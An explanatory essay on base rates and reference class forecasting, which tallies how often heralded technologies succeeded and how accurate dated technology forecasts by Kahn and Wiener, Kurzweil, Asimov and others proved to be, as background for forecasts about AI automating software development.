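# Base Rates of Transformative Technology Claims and Forecasts of Automated Software Development

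## What is a base rate, and when has a technology claim come true?

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurred. Forecasters use base rates when the details of a case are not enough to decide whom to believe. Inventors, companies and journalists have often claimed that a new technology would change the world, and some of those claims came true. The prediction that AI will soon automate software development is another such claim. A forecaster can ask how often earlier claims came true before looking at anything specific to AI, though the answer depends heavily on what counts as an earlier claim and what counts as coming true.

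In *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner explain base rates by asking whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes the passage. A good forecaster starts with the share of American households that own a pet, about 62%, and then adjusts it up or down for what is known about the Renzettis. That share is the base rate, and American households are the *reference class*, the set of past cases it comes from. Forecasting from how similar cases turned out is the *outside view*. Forecasting from the details and mechanisms of the case at hand, such as a small flat or a child's allergy, is the *inside view*.

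### The planning fallacy

The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) separated "case data" from "base-rate data". A publisher predicting a new novel's sales has case data about its author, style and plot, and base-rate data about the sales of other novels. They argued that people rely on case data even when it is scarce, and that one result is the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when they have missed such targets before. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also make the error when they are penalised for underestimating.

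Part of the trouble is that each risk can look negligible to a planner who considers it alone, even when the combined risk is large. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten possible mishaps, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, as the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The members each estimated how long they would need, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years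 later, but schools rarely used the result. This is a single anecdote, but it is telling because the expert already knew the base rate and had not applied it to his own project.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want experts to throw their impressions away. They wanted them to pull each impression towards the average of the class, by an amount that depends on how predictable such things are:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

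Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, which is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He believes he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and use that as a rough estimate of *r*. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

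They suggested this as better practice but had not evaluated it systematically. They anticipated the objection that a forecaster who always moves towards the average will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases exceptional. That seems right for a publisher with hundreds of titles. It is less reassuring for technology, where one invention such as the electric motor may matter more than all the failed gadgets of its century, and where missing the exception could be the more serious mistake.

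### From railways to inventions

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a planning procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The planner chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but still comparable to the new project, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The planner doesn't try to predict specific disruptions such as strikes or floods.

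Flyvbjerg had data on 172 completed road projects. 40% overran their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrun therefore adds 32% to the estimate for a road, or 57% for a railway. The first recorded use of this method was in October 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a quarter for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail figures instead, the consultants Ove Arup estimated that the project needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

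Planners can still consider the project's own details in the last step, which the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says includes judging whether the project is more or less risky than its class. According to Flyvbjerg, planners may use a smaller addition only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did.

Railways suit base-rate forecasting because many have been finished, each had a budget and an opening date, and "over budget" means much the same everywhere. Even then, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding past projects with valid data is the hardest part. Inventions are less suitable on all these counts, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new and unfamiliar. There is no historical fleet of fusion power plants to learn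 from, so planners of the British STEP fusion programme use fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and big transport schemes instead, as Woodruff, Durham and colleagues explain in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (2026). They regard this as the only practical route, but grant that the risks of one field may not transfer to another. The planners are also estimating only what a plant will cost, and the overruns of past tunnels have little bearing on whether fusion will matter to the world.

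The denominator is also hard to count, because an abandoned invention may leave only a few press cuttings, unlike an abandoned railway, which leaves an embankment and perhaps a public inquiry. A list of inventions that people still remember will therefore contain too many successes.

Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions were essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They suggested partly getting around this by comparing a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products exceeded their development budgets are easier to compare than the costs themselves. Base rates of technology claims use the same approach. A steam engine and a chatbot are very different machines, but people made promises about both, and a historian can check whether what they promised happened. Forecasters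 of AI still dispute which reference class is right, and have used classes as different as "ambitious STEM technology" and "notable mathematical conjectures", according to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*.

### Starting outside, then adjusting

Tetlock advises forecasters to take the outside view first and then adjust it cautiously with the inside view. The order matters because, as Kahneman and Tversky noted, people who start with their own plan and add a margin usually end up too close to where they began. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, respond to the objection that a case is unique by saying that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They describe how the economist Larry Summers doubled his assistants' estimates and then moved to the next unit of time, so that an hour's task became two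 days. They add that he would have relaxed the rule for an assistant who delivered on time.

An Econlib blogger goes further and argues that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and used only base rates. His evidence is his unbeaten record in public bets, which is a small sample of questions he chose himself.

Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, which need a way to score forecasts. The *Brier score* takes the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each possible outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), adds these up for each forecast, and averages over all forecasts. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for a forecaster who was always certain and always wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts, with an example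 in which rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by giving a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42. Anyone claiming special insight has to score lower than this base-rate forecast, as the actual forecasts in the example did, with 0.19.

Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament on forecasting world events, which Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that trained forecasters recorded which parts of their training they had used for each prediction. Predictions that used comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best technique (lower is better). Using base rates may have improved the predictions, or forecasters may have used them on questions where a good class was easy to find, and those questions may have been easier.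 The questions were mostly geopolitical and looked at most a few years ahead, and AI Impacts warns that the lesson may not carry over to technology or to longer periods. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance as forecasts approached five years ahead.

How far should the adjustment go? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer if one can supply the inputs. In its odds form it reads:

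prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The prior odds are 1:4 and the likelihood ratio is 3:1, so the odds after a positive result are 3:4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. The same calculation applies to a technology with a 20% chance of success. If 90% of eventual successes and 30% of failures had a working prototype at this stage, then having one raises that chance to about 43%. Excited press coverage would not change the chance if failures had received as much of it as successes.

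The base rate often supplies the prior odds, but Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the two. Base-rate data are facts about similar cases. A prior is the probability a person held before the latest evidence, and it may already include a good deal of inside view.

### Four tests of a technology claim

Most claims about a technology combine several promises, which an accurate count must assess separately: that the technology will work, that it will be widely adopted, that its effects will be as large as claimed, and that all this will happen by the stated date.

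Nuclear power is a mixed case. It works, and reactors have supplied electricity to grids since the 1950s. By most definitions it is also widely adopted, with more than 400 reactors in about thirty countries producing a little under a tenth of the world's electricity. Its effects fell well short of what was promised. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that his listeners' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", but utilities still charge households by the meter. (Strauss may have meant fusion, which does not yet supply commercial electricity.) Nuclear power also missed its forecast dates. In the early 1970s the commission expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but the country had about a hundred. A strict grader could use that thousand as the threshold and fail nuclear power on adoption too, so graders can disagree even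 about a single test.

Each added test can lower the base rate, sometimes sharply, but cannot raise it. Flyvbjerg has estimated that about one very large project in ten keeps to its budget, one in ten keeps to its schedule and one in ten delivers its promised benefits. Multiplying these rates gives one project in a thousand that does all three, and *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) repeats that figure. The multiplication is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, which is doubtful because delays raise costs. If the same projects passed every test, the joint rate would be one in ten. Finding the actual rate requires a count of projects that passed all three.

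The tests are not independent for technologies, because hardly any technology becomes widespread without working. It is therefore more useful to count conditionally, for example by asking how many of the technologies that worked also spread. In an invented example, 70 of 100 heralded technologies work, 35 of those spread, 14 of those have effects as large as their promoters claimed, and 5 of those do so on time. The base rate of success is then 70%, 35%, 14% or 5%, depending on the question, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can use the same list and still disagree. An investor with a loan falling due needs the 5% figure, while someone deciding whether to take the idea seriously might do better with the 35%. The date of the count also matters, since video calling failed commercially in the 1970s but was in everyday use by 2020.

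### What "transformative" can mean

The third test, on the size of the effects, is also ambiguous, because people use "transformative" in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, a technology is transformative if a great many people use it. The microwave oven meets this definition, though few economists would expect it to have measurably raised economic growth. In a stronger sense, the technology must change what firms produce, how they organise work, and how much each worker produces, as electricity and the shipping container did. In the strongest sense, the change must be comparable to the industrial revolution, which altered the pace of economic growth and moved most people in the affected countries out of farming.

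The base rate depends heavily on what "transformative" means. Widely used inventions number in the hundreds. Inventions that changed the economy are far fewer, and the count depends on who makes the list. In the strongest sense of the word, history has perhaps two cases, the industrial revolution and the coming of agriculture, and neither was a single invention that somebody announced in advance. With so few successes, a simple proportion is nearly useless, so forecasters use methods such as Laplace's rule, which assigns some probability even to an event that has never happened. A forecast that AI will be transformative in the way spreadsheets were needs different evidence from a forecast that it will be transformative in the way steam and factories were, and a good record for claims of the first kind lends very little support to the second.

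## How many heralded technologies went on to matter?

A fair count has to start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Such lists are rare, and one of the best comes from medicine. According to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) searched articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They picked out 101 articles that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease, and checked what had become of each promise by 2003. Researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomised trial, according to *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, and 19 had at least one trial with a positive result. Five were in licensed use and one was in wide use.

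As in the invented example of 100 technologies, the success rate depends on where the count begins:

| Count begins with | Technologies | Share in licensed use | Share in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every published promise | 101 | 5% | 1% |
| Those tested in a randomised trial | 27 | 19% | 4% |
| Those that worked in at least one trial | 19 | 26% | 5% |
| Those in licensed use | 5 | 100% | 20% |
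| Those in wide use | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Every row is correct, but each applies to a different situation. Someone reading about a discovery in a journal needs the top row, while a company whose drug has just done well in a trial can use the third. Someone writing a history of famous medicines is using the bottom row, where every promise came true. Looking only at medicines that succeeded is *survivorship bias*, which also puts too many successes on a list of remembered inventions.

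*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024) found a similar rate on a different list of 281 therapies, which it followed for at least ten years after their first published test in animals. Half reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won approval from the US regulator. The approval rate was 1% for diseases of the circulation and 20% for cancer, though the cancer figure is based on only 15 therapies. In the older count, promises were about ten times as likely to reach human experiments if one of the article's authors worked in industry. Companies may have helped those discoveries advance, or may have picked the better ones.

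These figures are probably too low for technology in general. A new drug has to work in the human body, do little harm and satisfy a regulator, while most gadgets and programs don't have to meet such strict requirements. The journal articles also appeared very early, often before anyone had built anything a patient could use.

### The hype cycle

Outside medicine, the most commonly used list is the *hype cycle*. The technology research firm Gartner has published it since 1995, and each edition places dozens of technologies along a curve of public expectations. A new technology attracts interest, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and drops into a "trough of disillusionment" when it disappoints. It then recovers along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary firms use it. British railways fit the pattern well. Investors bought railway shares in a 19th-century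 mania, the market crashed, and the companies used the money they had raised to lay track across the country.

Gartner's hype cycle curve ends in success, which is a strong claim to make about new technologies in general. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful. Fosdick wanted to help computer departments tell which technologies had a future, and he didn't assume that a technology would recover after the peak. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph three years later.

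*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) describes the hype cycle as the sum of a bell-shaped curve for hype and an S-shaped curve for the technology's maturity. The hype always fades, so the later rise comes entirely from the S-shaped curve. The line for a technology that never matures would drop and stay down. Anyone who draws the standard curve for a new technology is therefore assuming that it will succeed. Gerard complains that blockchain promoters used the curve this way, as a reason to expect recovery when they had the least evidence for one. Gartner does allow for failure, with a label for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau".

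Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He judged that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies had appeared early and then moved through the stages in roughly the expected order. More than 50 appeared for only one year. Some entries on the first chart, such as object-oriented programming, became so common that people stopped remarking on them. Speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades more, and "emergent computing" disappeared. A technology can leave the chart because it failed, became ordinary or was renamed by Gartner, so the single-year entries are not all failures.

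*The Economist* extended Mullany's work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. That fifth includes only the technologies that succeeded by that route, so it is a mistake to quote it, as people sometimes do, as a 20% success rate. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general bust, which is evidence against the hype cycle, but the people who were excited about them were still right.

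*The Economist* also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never climb out. Suppose that those that climb out are the same ones that complete the cycle. Then the fifth that completed it are four-tenths of those that entered the trough, so half of all the technologies entered it (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Six-tenths of that half, or roughly 30% of the total, fell in and stayed there. The other half avoided the trough, but the article does not give the share of them that spread, so the overall rate of adoption could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

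Even that range is uncertain, because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told *The Economist* that such data can't settle much. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* cites an analysis of 151 technologies by Kaivo-Oja (2020) that reached the opposite conclusion, that most pass through all five stages before they win wide acceptance. A study mainly of technologies that had already won acceptance would almost inevitably find this, and different rules for what counts as a peak or a trough could also produce the same result.

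Gartner now puts AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, at the peak of its hype cycle. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (Gartner, 2026) reports that only 17% of the organisations surveyed had deployed them, and more than 60% expected to within two years. *The Economist*'s count gives no good reason to be confident of either the slump or the recovery that the curve predicts next.

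### Breakthrough lists and the balloons that lost to satellites

*MIT Technology Review* has published a list of ten "breakthrough technologies" almost every year since 2001, choosing those with the potential to change people's lives. These roughly 240 dated selections should be well suited to estimating a base rate, but Duarte and Zhang (2025) point out in *techno-optimism and the flop* that the magazine has reassessed only its first list. They urge it to study its failures properly, and their examples include phones with 3D interfaces (on the 2010 list), nanomaterials that would instantly close wounds (2007) and cars that avoid accidents by communicating with each other (2015). They don't give a total number of failures, so the lists don't yet provide a base rate.

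When the magazine looked back at 2001, it found that data mining and natural language processing had thrived but flexible transistors and brain-machine interfaces had not, according to 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* (2021). The judgement on brain-machine interfaces already looks harsh, because several companies have since implanted devices that let paralysed patients control a computer.

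Publishers can also judge their own picks generously. In a press release from MIT Technology Review (2019), its chief executive said that past picks including cloud computing, Slack and self-driving trucks had gone on to revolutionise life and work. The claim is reasonable for cloud computing. But in 2019 companies were still testing self-driving trucks, nearly always with a person on board, so a stricter grader would have marked them undecided at best.

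Project Loon is harder to grade. Google planned to bring the internet to remote areas with high-altitude balloons, and the magazine put Loon on its 2015 list. Google shut the project down in 2021. By then SpaceX was launching its Starlink satellites, which now provide internet access in many of the places the balloons were meant for. Duarte and Zhang conclude that each technology on a list should be paired with the goal it serves, so that a grader can judge the two separately.

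Whether a technology counts as a failure depends on whether the reader cares about the technology itself or its goal. Loon was a failure for investors in balloons, who lost money. But the manager of a rural telephone company who wanted to know whether remote customers would soon have another way to get online should have counted it as a warning that came true. Several technologies often compete for the same goal, so the goal can be met even if most of them fail. A base rate for particular technologies will therefore usually understate how often the goals behind them are met. The exception is when all the competitors fail, as they have so far with commercial fusion power.

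### Have the economics borne out the sceptics?

In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019), the innovation scholar Jeffrey Funk argued that venture capitalists, consultants, universities and technology journalists all gain from exaggeration, and that little of what they had promised had appeared in the economic data. The share of American start-ups that were profitable when they went public had fallen to its lowest level since the dotcom bubble. Ride-hailing companies had lost more than $7 billion in 2018 alone. American productivity growth had slowed since 1970, and producing a new drug or a better microprocessor took many more researchers than before.

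Nanotechnology was one of Funk's main examples. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015. He put the actual market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped nanotechnologies, at far less than $5 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast was for the whole field and his figure covers only two materials, but the gap is very large.

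Seven years later, Funk's record is mixed. He doubted that hyperloop, a plan to send passenger pods through near-vacuum tubes, could justify its cost. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the companies formed to build it have all shut down. Carbon nanotubes still have not fulfilled their early promise, and WeWork, one of the loss-making start-ups Funk cited, filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Several of Funk's other targets did well. Uber made its first annual operating profit as a public company in 2023. Funk had said that this would take higher fares or lower pay for drivers, and American fares did rise. Tesla made its first annual profit in 2020, and by 2024 electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, were more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. Funk was right to mock the suggestion that people had already bought their last car, but he also stressed how hard it would be for driverless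 cars to handle every contingency. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026).

Losses turned out to be a poor guide to whether people would use a product, and they may be no better today. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion ("OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", The Next Web, November 2026). Heavy losses show that a company may not survive, but passengers kept using the railways after shareholders had lost their money.

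Funk also proposed a better test, which is whether a technology's cost and performance are steadily improving. He noted that car batteries were quickly getting cheaper but gave more weight to the small number of electric cars on the road. If he had relied on his own test, he would probably have been more hopeful about them.

### How few technologies change an economy

Productivity, which Funk emphasizes, is a stricter standard than adoption. ISB's *Sorting Hype from Reality* defines a *general-purpose technology*, a term economists use, as an innovation that brings long-lasting productivity gains across many industries. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples.

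The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the best-known list of transformative technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005). To qualify, a technology had to start with much room for improvement, become widely used, have many different uses, and create large opportunities for other inventions. They found 24 in about ten thousand years. The list begins with the domestication of plants and animals and includes writing, the printing press, railways and the computer, as well as ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. The last entry, nanotechnology, is a forecast, since they expected it to qualify at some point in the 21st century.

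Leaving out nanotechnology, thirteen of the 24 general-purpose technologies date from the steam engine onwards, or about one every twenty years. Gartner's charts named more than 200 technologies over roughly twenty years. If one of them was a general-purpose technology, the base rate for an entry on the charts is about half a percent. This estimate is very crude, because Gartner covers mostly information technology and many of its entries are narrow products that nobody expected to transform an economy.

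Large effects also take a long time to appear. The economic historian Paul David described this delay for electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and the big productivity gains came in the following decade.

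David's explanation was that factories had to change before electric motors could help much. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners at first just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was organized. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order the work required, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Many owners waited until their buildings and equipment wore out, since scrapping a working factory made little sense. David attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the switch to individual motors.

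A researcher who graded electric power in 1900 would have found that it worked, that factories had barely adopted it and that it had done almost nothing for productivity. The medical count covers about twenty years of follow-up, and the oldest of the magazine's breakthrough lists is only 25 years old, so both sets of failures may include some slow successes. Brooks thinks a technology needs about a human lifetime to reshape the world economy.

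Because of the lag, sceptics can't treat weak productivity figures as proof that a technology has failed. But the lag doesn't help enthusiasts much either, because a slow success and a permanent failure can look the same after twenty years, and the promoters of both will ask for more time. It also counts against the accuracy of forecasts that promised large effects within a few years.

### Important technologies that no list named

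All these counts start with technologies that somebody praised, so they can show how often the praise was deserved but not how many important technologies the list-makers overlooked. The smartphone first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, and Gerard found no sign that it had ever passed through the peak. The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *Not even wrong* that aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers all struck people as toys at first. They were expensive and worked badly, and it was hard to see what anyone would do with them.

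Evans's examples also have a survivorship problem, because people dismissed many other inventions as toys and were right. Ridicule is not evidence that an invention will succeed. To test whether list-makers have any skill, one would need to compare the technologies they named with the ones they passed over.

In a hypothetical example, experts praise 200 technologies, of which 20 turn out to matter, and ignore another 10,000, of which 20 also matter. A praised technology is then fifty times as likely to matter as an ignored one (10% versus 0.2%), even though nine out of ten praised technologies failed and the experts missed half of the important ones.

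## How accurate have dated technology forecasts been?

Forecasts that name a year can be checked for timing. Lists of heralded technologies rarely allow this, though they can show how many of the technologies eventually mattered. Researchers have graded old dated forecasts, and the share judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. For a single forecaster, Ray Kurzweil, it ranges from 7% to 86%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what graders counted as correct.

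### Forecasts with a window around the date

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a study by analysts working for the US Department of Defense, used one of the strictest rules for scoring dated forecasts. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

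The sample was 310 forecasts that the team could check against later events. The team later enlarged it, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). They drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Short-range forecasts again did better than long-range ones.

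The 14% figure is less secure because one member of the team later got a very different result with the same rule. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded 435 forecasts from well-known reports on technology, population, energy and the economy, all looking at least ten years ahead. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%, so the other subjects don't explain the difference from the earlier study. The choice of documents may explain it, because Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, picked them partly for their analytical rigour. The earlier study took forecasts from a much wider range of sources.

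Mullins also estimated that dates picked at random would succeed 21% of the time, on the generous assumption that every event happens within 59 years. Forecasts that extended a trend in measured data did clearly better, succeeding 49% of the time, while panels of experts did slightly worse, at 17%. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better. The poor result for experts may also not apply widely, since nearly all of their forecasts came from one 1964 report by the research organisation RAND.

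### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of dated forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge how many had arrived. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), the experts rated each forecast on a scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.

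The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. It gave its worst ratings to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. The experts agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

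Whether 45% is a good score depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. This wording is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 innovations they considered "less likely". They called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than that, they must have given each item a probability above 83%. They should then have expected at least 83 successes, but got about 45.

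The inference seems sound, although Kahn and Wiener also said in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Knowing their hit rate might still have helped a reader in 1967, who would have done well to read "very likely" as "about even."

### Military forecasts and a more lenient rule

The 76% figure comes from Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They gathered 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from sources written in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76, even though the scientists graded the forecasts about two years before 2020.

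Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast was entirely true if by 2020 any technologically developed country had tested a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a certain drone would exist in 2020, and an army first tested it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark that forecast correct, but Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong because they allow an error of only 30% of the forecast's length. For a 25-year forecast that is seven and a half years, so their window would not open until 2012. The lenient rule is reasonable because armies often put off buying a new weapon until they have a war to fight. But it tests only whether the technology works by the date, so a single successful prototype is enough even if nobody adopts it.

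Some of the forecasts also contradict each other, so one of them is almost certain to be counted as correct. For example, one source predicted that electromagnetic guns would operate on a gunship by 2020, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have them. Kott and Perconti cite for comparison a 1981 exercise on mental health care that was right about 13 of 18 developments after thirty years, but half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen, which are usually easier to get right.

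Kott and Perconti think the most serious gap in their study is that they didn't count the technologies that arrived but that nobody had forecast. This gap is common in the literature, and it means that a forecaster who made one safe prediction and missed everything else of importance would score 100%.

### Karnofsky, Luu and the record of futurists

The biggest public disagreement over scoring forecasts began with a question about AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and some critics replied that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To check this for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky hired the consultancy Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose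 them because they were famous for their stories, not because their predictions had come true.

Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and graded what it found as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky used the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Most had no date, so Arb generally filled in the average for the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky worked out each writer's success rate by leaving out the middle category. Counting that category as wrong gives the lower figures in the last column:

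| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the middle category | Success rate counting it as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got about 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got about 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Leech, who worked on the scoring at Arb, wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022)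 that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Karnofsky concluded that Heinlein's record was bad but that the group had done about as well as thoughtful people usually do at something they haven't worked at very hard.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Several had made no predictions precise enough to grade. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon had the highest score, at 10%.

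Kurzweil, an inventor who believes that technological progress keeps accelerating, scored 7% (4 out of 59) in Luu's grading. His business partner Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited in support, so the two counts don't cover exactly the same predictions, but differences between the samples could not plausibly explain the gap.

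One of Asimov's predictions shows how Arb's and Luu's scoring differed. Writing in 1983 about the world of 2019, Asimov said that the consequences of waste and pollution "will become more apparent and unbearable with time". Arb decided that this had happened and marked the prediction "unambiguously right", which counted as a success. Luu would exclude it from both the successes and the total number of predictions, because he thinks that saying an existing trend will get somewhat worse is hardly a prediction.

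Removing one such prediction would lower Asimov's rate only slightly, from 23 out of 52 (44%) to 22 out of 51 (43%). But if ten of his 23 successes were of this kind, removing them would leave 13 out of 42, or 31%. Luu also counts near misses as misses. If all 14 predictions in the middle category were near misses, the rate would drop to 13 out of 56, or 23%. In that case, two careful graders who agreed on all the facts could still give Asimov rates of 44% and 23%.

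Predictions with several parts widen the gap further. Kurzweil said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had appeared, while a grader who allowed partial credit would have given it some. Strict grading penalizes detailed forecasts, because someone who is right about each of four parts 70% of the time, independently, will get all four right only 24% of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup>).

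By contrast, vague wording can make forecasts look more accurate. *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that charitable readers tend to accept a vague prediction as roughly true. Vague wording can also make forecasts look less accurate, because readers may grade a claim the forecaster didn't mean, and most predictions picked at random turn out false.

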